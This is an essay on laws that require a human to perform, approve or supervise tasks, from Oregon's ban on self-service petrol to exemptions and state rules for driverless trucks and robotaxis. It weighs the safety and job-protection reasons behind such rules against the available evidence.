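# Legal requirements that humans perform tasks, and whether they remain justified for AI

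## How the law reserves tasks for people, and why

Many laws permit a task only if a person performs, approves or supervises it. A vehicle needs a driver, a prescription needs a prescriber, and some decisions about a citizen's rights need an official who has looked at the case. Legislators wrote many of these rules when no machine could do the work, so they had little reason to ask whether a person was necessary. Now that software drives cars and drafts legal documents, governments have begun to ask that question. In 2025 the White House invited the public to identify federal rules that hinder AI.

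A *human requirement* is a legal rule that allows a task only if a person performs, approves or supervises it. It prohibits *autonomous performance*, in which a system completes a task without a person performing, approving or supervising that instance of it. Whether a human requirement still makes sense depends on the reasons for it, which are easier to see in a case that doesn't involve AI.

### Oregon's petrol pumps

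In 1951 Oregon banned most motorists from filling their own tanks and required an attendant to do it. New Jersey had passed a similar ban two years earlier and still has it. Deminski (2026), in *More Buc-ee’s opening but not in NJ for this very dumb reason*, blames New Jersey's ban for keeping Buc-ee's, a Texan chain of travel stops, out of the state.

Accounts of the motive for Oregon's 1951 ban on self-service petrol differ slightly. Selsky (2023), in *'It's about time'*, reports that lawmakers cited safety, including the danger of slipping on a wet forecourt. *Self-serve gas will be legal in Oregon when governor signs bill* (Foden-Vencil, 2023) adds that they wanted to keep attendants in work. In 1991 the legislature enacted seventeen findings in defence of the ban, which Public.Law's *ORS 480.315* reproduces. The legislators declared that trained attendants reduce the risk of fire, and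 that cashiers at self-service stations often cannot see the pumps clearly. They said that drivers who leave their cars face crime, slick surfaces and toxic fumes, and that these hazards are worse for customers who are old, disabled or pregnant. They also said that stations in other states charge more for full service, so people who cannot serve themselves pay extra, and that self-service brings no lasting cut in prices and puts young people out of work. Another finding concerned the decline of repair shops at petrol stations.

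These claims should be assessed separately. On fire risk, Foden-Vencil cites a National Fire Protection Association estimate of more than 4,000 fires a year at American petrol stations, with an average of three deaths and 43 injuries. But close to half of those fires involve no vehicle (they start in the building's wiring or in a dumpster), and the figures for fires at the pump do not separate mechanical failure from human error, so they cannot be used to work out how many fires an attendant would have prevented.

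The Petroleum Equipment Institute, a trade body, received 36 reports of petrol vapour igniting during refuelling between September 1999 and late January 2000. Investigators blamed static electricity every time. Americans were then refuelling 11 to 12 billion times a year, so there was fewer than one reported ignition per hundred million refuellings. The reports came in by word of mouth, so the true number was surely higher, but even a risk ten times as high would be small.

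Pharr (2023), a study of such static fires, does recommend compulsory attendants, but to make sure customers follow the safety codes while they refuel. Oregon required attendants to pump the fuel themselves. It also made exceptions that fit badly with a serious fear of fire. Farmers and truck drivers with a card for a commercial station could always serve themselves, and the state fire marshal lifted the ban on self-service during heat waves and wildfires.

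Oregon allowed self-service in its rural counties from January 2018 and kept the ban elsewhere, which made the claim about prices testable. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the economist Vitor Melo compared daily prices in the two groups of counties from 2016 to 2019, using prices that drivers reported to the app GasBuddy. Repeal lowered the price by 4.4 cents a gallon on average, or about $90 a year for a household with three drivers. That contradicts the 1991 finding, at least for rural Oregon in the two years after repeal.

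The jobs argument weakened as vacancies for attendants rose. Portland Monthly's *Oil Crisis* (2024) gives state figures of 200 unfilled attendant posts in 2017 and 596 in 2022, of which employers described 93 per cent as difficult to fill. In small towns, drivers low on fuel sometimes found the station closed because the owner could not hire anyone. A rule that reserves work for people does little for them when few want the work. Still, vacancies in one town do not help an attendant who loses a job in another, and the union UFCW Local 555 kept up its opposition. It estimated that one layoff at each of Oregon's 2,000 or more stations would take millions of dollars a year out of wages, benefits and payroll taxes. In October 2023 the union filed an initiative to restore the ban (OPB, 2023).

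The remaining argument for the ban is that disabled drivers have real difficulty refuelling, which a narrower rule might address. A bill summarised by the Oregon Legislature (1995) would have repealed the ban and required staff to fill a disabled motorist's tank at the lowest price. Oregon law now includes a similar duty, requiring staff to help a person with a disability refuel on request (Counsel Stack, *Oregon § 480.344*). But the legislators of 1991 found that other states had tried to require such help and failed. The choice between the ban and the narrower duty therefore depends on whether stations obey the duty.

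Oregon relaxed its rule in steps. In 2015 the legislature allowed self-service at night in counties of fewer than 40,000 people, and in 2017 it allowed self-service at all hours in small eastern counties (Brennan, 2023, *HB 2426 -1 Staff Measure Summary*). A 2023 bill extended it to the populous counties, with conditions. Under *ORS 480.332* (Public.Law), a station there may have no more self-service pumps than attended ones, must designate at least one person to provide attended service, may offer self-service only while someone is available to pump, and must charge the same price at both kinds of pump. According to The Chronicle, Governor Tina Kotek signed the bill with some hesitation because she worried that stations might not keep enough staff.

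The compromise follows the reasons for the ban fairly closely. Legislators gave up the claim that customers generally can't handle a nozzle safely, but kept an attendant for those who need or want one, which also saves some of the jobs. The price rule spares disabled drivers a surcharge, though a station that must still pay an attendant has less savings to pass on to customers. The chapter no longer contains the seventeen findings. For decades, however, the ban had stayed in force even if the evidence for it changed, because nothing in the statute made it lapse when a finding proved false.

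### Explicit and implicit requirements

Oregon's present law is an *explicit requirement*, meaning that it names the role a person must fill. Rules requiring two pilots or a physician's review are also explicit. A station with an excellent refuelling robot and no attendant would break Oregon's law. An *implicit requirement* does not mention automation, but nobody can obey it unless a person is present or acts. In *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article on the role of people in algorithmic decisions, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) observe that many laws call for the involvement of "a person", "an individual" or "a citizen". They think such words probably mean a human being for now. Implicit requirements are hard to find by searching statutes, and they seldom come with findings like Oregon's, because their drafters were not choosing between a person and a machine.

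Crootof and colleagues define a *human in the loop* as a person who takes part in a particular decision that an algorithm helps to make. They deliberately leave effectiveness out of the definition, so it covers an official who approves every output without reading it as well as a doctor who consults a diagnostic program. They also warn that whether a human is in the loop depends on how broadly the task is defined. For example, if operating a lift means only moving it between floors, no human has been in the loop since the lift operators left, but if it includes choosing the floor, every passenger is in the loop.

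The same ambiguity limits what we can learn from the Oregon case. Self-service moved the work of refuelling from an employee to the customer, so the ban on it was a rule about which humans could do the work. An automated station would remove the customer's labour as well. It could in principle address the worries about slips, fumes and disability that self-service made worse, but it would do nothing for the attendant's wages.

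### What the rules fix

Rinehart (2026) divides legal requirements that humans perform tasks by what those requirements settle. The essay, *Human-by-Law*, was written for the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank that favours free markets.

- Who may act. Under section 503(b) of the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner whom the law licenses to administer it.
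- Who must be present. Oregon's station must have its one attendant, even if every customer that day prefers to pump.
- Who decides. When a Colorado government agency uses facial recognition to make decisions with legal effects for individuals, section 24-18-303 of the state's statutes requires "meaningful human review", by trained people with the authority to change the decision.
- Who controls the machine. Article 8 of the international road traffic conventions of 1949 and 1968, as first written, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who is able to control it.
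- Who bears responsibility. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed American company certify its annual and quarterly reports.

One task can fall under several of these. A legislature that lets software control a vehicle still has to decide who is legally responsible for a crash, and a company that lets software prepare its accounts still needs two officers to sign for them.

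The law most often controls who may do a task through an *occupational licence*, a government permission that qualified individuals need to do a defined activity legally. The definition of the activity matters as much as the qualifications, because it determines who needs the licence. Rinehart describes a North Carolina case in which a federal court upheld the state's restriction on people who used drones to make maps and models that counted as surveying, which the state reserves for licensed surveyors. According to Rinehart, about a fifth of all American jobs require formal certification.

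A machine cannot hold such a licence under present law. Rinehart calls licensing the strongest form of exclusion because skill makes no difference to it. A program could answer every examination question correctly and still be ineligible to apply. Licensing rules assume a human applicant. Boards ask about education and character, and they discipline members by suspending them or ending their careers, penalties that threaten only someone with a career. Software can therefore do licensed work either by assisting a licence holder who adopts the work as their own, or after the legislature exempts the system or redefines the activity so that it no longer needs a licence.

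### Requiring, encouraging, discouraging, prohibiting

Crootof and colleagues distinguish four ways the law affects whether people take part in automated work. The most visible is requiring a person to take part.

Law also *encourages* human involvement, by making it cheaper or safer to keep a person involved. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, software that supports a health professional's decision is generally exempt from regulation as a medical device if the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption saves developers considerable time and money, and the team behind Sepsis Watch, a system at Duke University that warns of sepsis, worked with officials to ensure that it qualified. Liability also gives developers a reason to leave the final decision to a physician, because a physician who accepts a program's wrong diagnosis is more likely to pay for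 the error than the program's developer. Government agencies have a reason to involve a person because this makes their decisions harder to challenge on due process grounds. Teachers in Houston successfully challenged an algorithm that rated their work by arguing that its secrecy denied them due process.

In other areas the law discourages human involvement, often by not requiring it. No rule requires a person to approve each share trade, and because trading algorithms act in millionths of a second, no firm that competes on speed will add that step voluntarily. A duty to maximise returns for shareholders adds to the pressure. YouTube reportedly automates the removal of copyrighted material partly because human review would create an expectation that it properly analyse fair use, which is slow and costly. Liability can also discourage human involvement. If diagnostic software became the accepted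 standard of care, a doctor who overruled it and was wrong would risk being held liable.

In 2023, Crootof and colleagues knew of no law that prohibited human involvement, though the legal scholar Orly Lobel had proposed such prohibitions for cases in which a person's intervention would add error or bias. Mandatory sentencing rules limited human involvement without prohibiting it, by narrowing what judges could decide for themselves.

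Because these effects combine, repealing a human requirement may change less than its critics hope. A hospital that no longer had to have a physician confirm a diagnosis might keep the physician anyway to carry the liability. In share trading, by contrast, the incentives discourage human involvement, so only a requirement would bring a person back.

### What the person is for

Crootof and colleagues complain that lawmakers who put a person into an automated process seldom explain what they want the person to do, and that adding a person does not by itself fix a faulty algorithm. They describe nine roles that a lawmaker might have in mind. The right-hand column of the table applies a test to each role. An *outcome justification* is a reason for a human requirement that depends on results, such as fewer accidents or errors. A *non-outcome justification* would hold even if the machine did the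 task better.

| Role | Example | Kind of justification |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | A caseworker checks an automated accusation of benefit fraud before the state acts on it | Outcome |
| Resilience | A pilot takes over when the autopilot puts the aircraft into a dive | Outcome |
| Justification | An official tells a prisoner why the board refused parole | Both |
| Dignity | A person weighs someone's case, out of respect for them as a person | Mainly non-outcome |
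| Accountability | A physician makes the final diagnosis and answers for it | Both |
| Stand-in | A reviewer's presence shows that regulators have done something about automation | Neither, unless the reviewer also fills another role |
| Friction | A broker approves each trade, which slows trading down | Outcome |
| "Warm body" | A driver stays in an automated lorry so as to keep the job | Non-outcome |
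| Interface | A tax adviser enters a client's details into specialised software and explains the result | Outcome |

The reason people usually give first is that humans correct errors, and there is evidence for it. Michigan's unemployment agency once let a system called MIDAS accuse people of fraud and begin to take money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. An audit found that 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a human reviewer took part. The state later agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud. The reviewers made a large difference, but they still let through many false accusations. Justifying a requirement by its outcomes always invites this sort of comparison, and the justification weakens as the machine improves. If MIDAS had been wrong in only one in ten thousand cases, the same review might have introduced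 more errors than it removed.

Dignity is harder to classify because the argument for it takes two forms. In what Crootof and colleagues call the strong form, a program that makes an important decision about someone reduces that person to an object, and only a human decision-maker can avoid this, however accurate the software becomes. The weaker form holds that people deserve to have somebody consider their circumstances and hear their objections. Many find this more persuasive, but advances in AI could weaken it, since it depends on what the decision-maker does, and a machine might come to do some of that. Under either form, having an official make the decision does not protect dignity if the official never reads the file.

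Justification and accountability can likewise matter both for their effect on outcomes and apart from it. A person's explanation may expose a mistake in time to correct it, but the state may also owe a prisoner an explanation whether or not there was a mistake. Similarly, a physician who will answer for an error has a motive to take care, and a patient who has suffered an error may have a claim to an answer from someone whether or not accountability makes physicians more careful. But accountability is fair only if the person had the power and time to decide otherwise, and wasn't merely there to take the blame for the developer.

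Job protection, the "warm body" role, passes the test for a non-outcome justification because a driver's need for wages does not depend on how well the lorry drives itself. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, whom Crootof and colleagues discuss, argues that meaningful work matters to people's self-worth and to the government of their communities, and that wages keep the economy going by paying for what it produces. The objection is that protecting jobs can harm others, such as patients who suffer additional injuries when doctors keep a task that a machine does more safely. The case for job protection can also be weakened by facts unrelated to the machine's performance, as Oregon's unfilled vacancies showed.

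Protecting incumbents from competition is a different motive from protecting jobs, though the two often occur together. Incumbent protection is for firms or licence holders who would lose customers to a cheaper rival, rather than workers who would lose their wages, and it can keep prices high even where nobody's job is in danger. Lawmakers rarely admit to this motive, and the courts did not read it into Oregon's ban. According to the notes of decisions in the Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 480*, a business that complained of unfair competition lost its case in 1990 because injury to business interests was not among the harms the law was meant to prevent.

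Both motives tend to appear in the language of safety. Crootof and colleagues point out that professionals have an interest in keeping their work and can easily say that someone has to catch the machine's mistakes. Sometimes that is true. But if mistakes are the real concern, a legislature could demand better software instead, and people who are really arguing for jobs will then look for another reason to refuse. Oregon's legislators at least listed unemployment explicitly, so when station owners told them they could not fill jobs, everyone knew which finding was in dispute.

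## Driverless trucks and cars

The officials who wrote the federal rule on warning triangles regulated only trucks with drivers, so they were not trying to keep a human in the role, as Oregon's legislators were with petrol pump attendants. Under section 392.22(b) of the federal motor carrier regulations, a truck driver who stops on a highway or its shoulder for any reason other than ordinary traffic must switch on the hazard flashers and, within ten minutes, set out three reflective triangles or at least six fusees (hand-lit flares). On a divided highway these go about 10, 100 and 200 feet behind the truck. If a bend or hill crest hides the truck, the driver must place a device 100 to 500 feet away in that direction to give approaching motorists ample warning.

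A truck with nobody in it cannot comply with the rule on warning triangles, so the rule implicitly requires a human. In its 2018 guidance, *Automated Vehicles 3.0*, the Department of Transportation announced that its trucking regulations would no longer assume that a driver is human or is on board, but the triangle rule continued to assume both.

### The equivalence test

A company that cannot comply with a trucking regulation can ask the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the agency that enforces it, for an exemption of up to five years. The agency applies an *equivalence test*, under which it may grant the exemption only if safety is likely to be at least as great as it would be under the regulation. The applicant must supply a safety analysis, and the public can comment on it.

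The test concerns only safety, so FMCSA cannot use it to protect drivers' jobs or count a company's savings in the company's favour. In practice, the test also tends to compare one precaution with another, and the dispute over warning triangles has been almost entirely about the lights that would replace them. Comparing whole vehicles may be more important, because a truck that never gets tired might cause fewer crashes overall even if its warning lights were slightly worse than triangles.

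In March 2023, the agency published an exemption application from Waymo, best known for its driverless taxis, and Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks. According to FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024), the companies wanted to replace the triangles with flashing amber beacons on the cab, arguing that a truck without a human on board could not feasibly obey the existing rule. The exemption would cover trucks with a Level 4 system, which drives the truck within defined conditions without needing a person to take over. It would cover "similarly situated companies" as well as the two applicants, and would allow "any configuration of similar effectiveness" as well as the beacons they had tested.

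The agency received 51 comments, of which 25 broadly supported the application, 25 raised concerns and one was neutral. Supporters included truck makers, technology firms, hauliers and the National Fraternal Order of Police, which hoped that granting it would yield data for a better rule for all trucks. Those with concerns included transport unions, a towing association, safety campaigners and the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents small trucking businesses. The agency refused the application in December 2024.

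### What the 2022 studies found

The applicants had submitted two studies. For one, Waymo paid the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute to test 48 drivers on a closed track, half by day and half by night. The drivers came upon a stopped truck on the shoulder, in the lane ahead, and on the shoulder after a curve. At the curve in daylight, all 12 drivers detected and recognised the truck when it was marked with warning triangles, but only 9 of the other 12 did when it was marked with beacons.

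The agency described the beacons' performance there as significantly worse, which overstates the statistical evidence. If the two devices worked equally well, three misses among 24 drivers would all fall in the beacon group by chance about one time in nine. However, the equivalence test required the applicants to show that the beacons were probably as good, not the agency to prove that they were worse, and a dozen drivers per device were too few to show that either.

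Aurora ran the other study on Interstate 45 in Texas. It parked a truck on the shoulder and used sensors to record how more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted, without their drivers knowing about the experiment. The company displayed beacons for eight minutes and then triangles for eight minutes at each of four places (a straight stretch, a left curve, a right curve and a site beyond the crest of a hill), by day and again by night, for a total of about 64 minutes of beacon use. Motorists reacted to the beacons slightly more often than to the triangles overall (by 2.75 per cent), but slightly less often in five of the eight combinations of site and lighting.

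Neither team measured how motorists react to a stopped truck with no warning device. This is the most serious gap in the evidence, because drivers slow down or move over for a parked truck anyway. Similar reactions to beacons and triangles might mean that both work well, or that motorists were reacting to the truck itself. A longer trial of the same design would not have shown which explanation was right.

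FMCSA had other reasons for refusing. The beacons sit on the cab, at the front of the truck, so drivers approaching from behind must see them from further away than a triangle to get the same warning. A tall trailer, a bend or a hill might hide them. People had apparently switched on the beacons in both studies, so nobody had shown that a Level 4 truck would do so promptly. The applicants also wanted a nationwide exemption for unnamed companies and loosely specified equipment, based on tests at one track in Virginia and on one stretch of road in Texas. The agency invited a narrower application, with better-defined beacons for named companies in particular places.

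### From waiver to exemption

Aurora sued in January 2025. That October FMCSA, now under a new administration, granted it a waiver. Truck Drivers US reported that Aurora planned to drop the lawsuit. A waiver must pass the same safety test as an exemption but lasts at most three months, and the agency can grant one without asking for public comment. FMCSA issued further waivers in January and April 2026. Other companies could use them after notifying the agency, and Kodiak, another developer of self-driving trucks, did so. According to FMCSA's *Letter to Aurora Operations, Inc* (2026), a company using the waiver had to report within five days any crash that happened while the beacons were on or should have been.

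The waiver let Aurora gather the operating data it had lacked in 2024. Aurora used the data in a new application for a five-year exemption, which the agency described in April 2026 in *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (FMCSA, 2026), a notice with the same title as the earlier refusal. Between 10 October 2025 and 9 January 2026, 34 of Aurora's trucks travelled more than 500,000 miles. The beacons flashed for nearly ten hours in total, without any fault that the company knew of, and no truck was in a collision while stopped with its beacons on. Aurora also resubmitted the two studies from 2022.

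The mileage is nearly irrelevant, because a warning device does nothing while the truck is moving. The relevant figure is the ten hours of flashing, little more than a minute for every thousand miles. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, zero collisions in ten hours rules out only a rate worse than about one every three hours and twenty minutes, so even a very poor warning device could have achieved the same result. The waiver period does give some support to the more modest claim that the equipment is reliable and that automated trucks switch it on, which was one of the agency's doubts in 2024. It could not show whether passing motorists were as safe as they would have been with triangles.

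FMCSA granted the exemption in October 2026. It runs from 7 October 2026 to 7 October 2031 (Cruz, 2026, *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*). It covers Aurora and any other operator of equivalent trucks that notifies the agency and shows that it meets the conditions. The beacons must flash to the front and rear from designated points on the cab, reach a set brightness and have redundant power. They must come on as soon as possible and within five minutes, half the time allowed for a driver to set out triangles. The trucks may not carry passengers or hazardous materials, and each may use the beacons only in the conditions for which its operator has validated it. Operators must report every year, and within five days of certain accidents.

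The agency concluded from Aurora's studies and test data that, under these conditions, the beacons would be at least as safe as triangles. The conditions resolve several of the 2024 objections. They replace a vague description of the beacons with a specification, deal with power failure, and let the agency monitor results. But a comparison with an unmarked truck is still missing, and the exemption is still open to the whole industry. The agency may well be right about the equipment, but the published measurements do not prove it.

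The agency also counted in the beacons' favour that nobody would have to walk into traffic to place a triangle. It gave this argument no weight in 2024, because that application concerned trucks with no driver to protect. In the later application, Aurora asked for an exemption that would apply even with a person in the cab, and suggested that the agency consider extending it to ordinary trucks. Avoiding the walk into traffic protects drivers in those trucks but doesn't make a truck with an empty cab any safer, and if it justifies beacons at all, it justifies them for every truck on the road.

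### The truckers' objections

OOIDA urged its members to oppose the exemption, and hundreds of truck drivers wrote to the agency. *Driverless truck fleets could expand with FMCSA exemption* (2026), an article in OOIDA's magazine, Land Line, quotes some of them. Michael Eaton argued that triangles matter more for "advance warning distance" than for visibility, because they stand hundreds of feet behind the truck and give approaching drivers extra seconds to react.

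The arithmetic partly supports Eaton. A car at 68 miles an hour covers about 100 feet a second, so it reaches a triangle 200 feet behind the truck two seconds before it reaches the truck. On a straight road, a bright light high on the cab could make up for those two seconds by being visible from much further away, and it starts working while a human driver would still be looking for the triangles. The light cannot make up for them around a blind bend, because a triangle placed before the bend warns motorists who cannot see the cab. Interstate highways have few such bends, so the danger is smaller for trucks that keep to them. OOIDA also complained that Aurora's evidence did not cover enough kinds of weather, lighting, traffic and road, which was true of both 2022 studies.

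Another driver, Chris Hughes, asked who would be responsible for an accident: the carrier, the manufacturer or the software company. That is a serious question, but legislators can decide who pays for a driverless truck's crash whether or not anyone sets out warning triangles. On its campaign page, OOIDA openly told members that the triangles mattered because companies wanted the exemption in order "to remove human operators from trucks". The obscure duty to place reflectors had become one of the few rules opponents could use to resist driverless trucks in general, although the procedure allowed them to argue only about reflectors.

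Cars face implicit requirements too, because federal vehicle standards developed on the assumption that a person would be at the controls. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, builds a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals. In July 2026 it received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026). Such exemptions let regulators proceed one company at a time without changing the underlying rules. Lockridge (2026), in *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking*, describes the Department of Transportation's September 2026 strategy, which includes plans for general regulations on driverless trucks.

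### Treaties that name a driver

A regulator can replace a warning triangle because another device might also warn traffic. Finding a substitute is harder when the law names the driver. Article 8 of both the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic and its 1968 Vienna successor requires a driver in control. The states that agreed these texts wanted common rules for motorists who crossed borders, and the ordinary meaning of traffic included a driver.

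The parties to the Vienna convention have since changed it twice to accommodate automation. An amendment in force from March 2016 allows systems that influence how a vehicle drives if they meet international technical regulations or if the driver can override them or switch them off. This allowed driver assistance but still required a driver. The larger change came in July 2022 with Article 34 *bis*, which treats the requirement of a driver as satisfied while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules and national law on its operation. The article applies only in the territory of the state whose law allows the system.

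Article 34 *bis* left Article 8 in force and let each country decide when to stop insisting on it. It did not include an equivalence test. A state may demand strong evidence of safety before it lets software drive, but the article does not specify how much.

The 1949 convention has no such article, and the United States is a party to it but not to the later convention. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, argued in *Automated Vehicles Are Probably Legal in the United States* (2014) that the 1949 convention probably permits automated driving as long as a person can intervene. That reading fits a car with someone behind the wheel better than an empty one, though a company might argue that its remote staff can intervene. In practice, the treaty has not kept driverless taxis out of American cities.

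Changing a treaty does not change domestic law either. India, for example, requires drivers to keep their vehicles under "effective control", which presupposes that someone is driving. The transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, gave a different reason for keeping driverless cars out. He told reporters in 2017 that India would not allow them because they would take drivers' jobs, and he repeated the point in 2023. If protecting jobs is the real reason, better software will not change the policy. It would make the policy more urgent, because more capable driverless cars would threaten more jobs.

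### Human operators in California's trucks

California's legislature tried to add an explicit requirement for human operators in heavy autonomous trucks. Assembly Bill 316, which Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry introduced in 2023, would have required a trained human safety operator in any autonomous vehicle of more than 10,000 pounds on public roads. It would also have required the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to report on the vehicles' effects on safety and employment, and given the legislature a chance to review the evidence before the department allowed the vehicles to run without an operator. The bill passed the Assembly 69 to 4 and the Senate 36 to 2.

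Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2023. In his veto message, he called the bill unnecessary because the DMV could already regulate heavy autonomous vehicles and was working on rules with experts. He separately directed the state's labour agency to develop ways to soften the effects on employment. Aguiar-Curry brought back the human operator requirement in Assembly Bill 2286, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

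At the time of the vetoes, California did not allow even the testing of autonomous trucks of this weight, so the bills would not have changed whether any truck had a person in the cab. They concerned who would decide whether the operator could be removed once the ban ended. The bills would have given elected legislators a say in that decision, informed by a report on jobs. Newsom preferred to leave it to a department whose expertise is in vehicles.

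The department lifted the ban on 28 April 2026. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, describes stricter permit, reporting and enforcement rules for all makers of autonomous vehicles. Truck developers must test with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply to operate commercially. Trucking Dive reports that they must cover 500,000 miles in each phase and submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the hardware, software and operations are safe.

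Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits in August. For now their trucks must have a safety driver behind the wheel, and may not test on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less except on a direct route between destinations. California requires the driver as a stage in testing, and the requirement ends for a company that completes the stage and satisfies the department. Oregon's ban on self-service, by contrast, stayed in force for decades regardless of whether the reasons for it still held.

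A million test miles should expose common faults, such as trouble with road works or merging traffic. But American roads have roughly one death per hundred million miles driven, so a truck could be several times as deadly as a human driver and still finish both phases without killing anyone. Evidence about rare disasters therefore has to come mostly from the safety case.

Teamsters California, a union body, petitioned the superior court in Alameda County on 5 August 2026 to have these rules repealed. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, points out that the case is more about procedure than technology. The union argues that the DMV avoided a legal duty to study and publish the economic impact of driverless heavy trucks, and that it did not properly weigh the risk to other road users. California agencies must prepare a full economic assessment for any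 regulation with an expected impact above $50 million, which may be why the union alleges that truck companies will spend hundreds of millions of dollars to enter the state.

The permits were issued and took effect while the petition was pending. Even if the union wins, the department could carry out the missing study and adopt similar rules again. *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) describes the dispute as a test for California's next governor, who will have to balance labour's concerns against a priority of the technology industry. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor might sign the kind of bill he twice vetoed.

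A 2026 proposal in Minneapolis would require autonomous vehicles in the city to have a human operator on board. This would extend the requirement to city streets, where driverless taxis have done most of their driving.

Members of Congress have proposed bills that would override such rules. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2017 would have barred states from regulating the design and performance of automated cars. It passed the House of Representatives but died in the Senate, and it did not cover heavy commercial trucks. The AMERICA DRIVES Act, which Representative Vince Fong of California introduced in July 2025, would let those trucks run between states with nobody on board, allow beacons on the cab in place of triangles, and override conflicting state laws. Congress had evidently not passed it by October 2026, when Aurora still needed an exemption for its beacons.

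A national rule would simplify interstate freight, since a truck that needs an operator only in California must stop at the border to pick one up. But state rules have let Texas and California try different policies, and the evidence about driverless trucks comes from places that allowed them early. A federal override would end the comparison before anyone knows which state's policy was better.

### What Waymo's record can show

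The safety argument for requiring a driver is that removing the driver would lead to more injuries. Waymo has by far the most evidence on this. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, November 2026).

Waymo did the analysis itself and chose what to count as a comparable driver. This is a reason for caution, because human drivers do not report every crash and city streets are more dangerous per mile than open roads. But the benchmark would have to overstate human crashes more than fivefold to erase the gap. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, also compared insurance claims, which do not depend on the same crash reports. In 2024 it examined 25.3 million driverless miles and found 92 per cent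 fewer claims for bodily injury than for human-driven cars.

Deaths are harder to assess because they are much rarer. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no deadlier than American drivers, who then averaged 1.09 deaths per hundred million miles. Waymo has only just driven 275 million miles, and its record includes a death. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. The Waymo was not to blame, but a few such crashes can decide a comparison of death rates.

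Ordinary road safety is therefore a weak reason to require a human driver in taxis on city streets. Anyone who still supports the requirement needs to explain which injuries the driver would prevent, and why those would outnumber the injuries human drivers cause. Lobel goes further and argues for a duty to automate where machines are safer.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Its taxis kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. By the end of the month the company had issued two safety recalls, and Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls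 On The Same Day* that one of them still had no fix.

The incident does not contradict the 82 per cent figure, since a car that drives into a closed road without hitting anyone is not counted as an injury crash. But it shows a danger that such a count can miss until someone is hurt. Most human drivers would understand a patrol car blocking the road, even if they had never seen that exact arrangement. Cars that run the same software can also all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas human drivers' mistakes are mostly independent. This is the strongest safety argument for having a person in the vehicle who can take over in situations the designers did not foresee, though it assumes that the person would be paying attention.

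California withdrew permission for the roads where the software had failed and kept it where the record was good, rather than putting drivers back into the cars. Such a restriction addresses the specific weakness and can end once the company fixes it. A requirement to have a driver everywhere would also have covered city streets, where the evidence is against requiring one. But a targeted restriction depends on the regulator noticing the weakness in time, and here it acted only after cars had entered the closure.

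Waymo's figures should not be applied to trucks. A loaded articulated truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, takes much longer to stop than a car, and spends most of its time at the speeds and on the kind of road where Waymo has recently had trouble. The trucks' own record is short. At the pace of its waiver period, Aurora's 34 trucks would need more than a century to cover Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. Two thousand trucks, each driving at the same rate, would need a little over two years. A government that requires proof about deaths before it allows a large fleet will therefore never get that proof, but allowing the fleet first exposes other motorists to risk while the evidence is gathered.

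Those who want to keep the driver can fairly reply that the public never agreed to that experiment, and that an operator in the cab costs little while the fleets are small. Their opponents can point out that crashes involving large trucks killed almost 5,500 people in the United States in 2023. Other motorists caused many of those crashes, but tired and distracted truck drivers caused some, and if the software drives better, each year of delay allows crashes it would have prevented. On present evidence, requiring an operator in trucks temporarily, with set conditions for ending the requirement, is easier to defend than requiring one permanently or not at all.

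### The argument about jobs

None of this would reassure the Teamsters about employment. Missoula Current quotes their complaint that self-driving trucks have "the potential to eventually wipe out the jobs of more than 200,000" drivers employed in California. That figure is a count of the drivers whose work might be at risk, with no estimate of when. Aurora told federal regulators in 2026 that it had 109 heavy trucks and expected to have more than 200 across several states by the end of the year, with thousands to follow over five years. A fleet of 200 trucks will not put California's drivers out of work, but one that grows at that rate for a decade might, and by then it would be late to start planning.

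The best case for the drivers concerns their livelihoods and does not depend on any claim about safety. Truck driving pays people without a degree a living wage, and many drivers have spent years building a career on a commercial licence. If software replaces them, shippers and technology companies gain, while the drivers bear the losses despite having no part in the decision. Requiring a human operator would slow the change and give drivers some bargaining power over its terms. The union's narrower demand, that the state estimate the losses before permitting them, is reasonable even to someone who expects the trucks to be safe.

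The case against requiring an operator in every cab is that everyone who buys goods shipped by road pays part of the cost of preserving drivers' wages. The rule also keeps people in work that takes them away from home for days and exposes them to crashes, to do a job that may shrink to watching a screen. Money for retraining or early retirement would help drivers more directly, without raising freight prices for as long as the rule lasted. But nobody is required to provide that money. Newsom's vetoes blocked the operator requirement immediately, while drivers were offered a process for developing recommendations.

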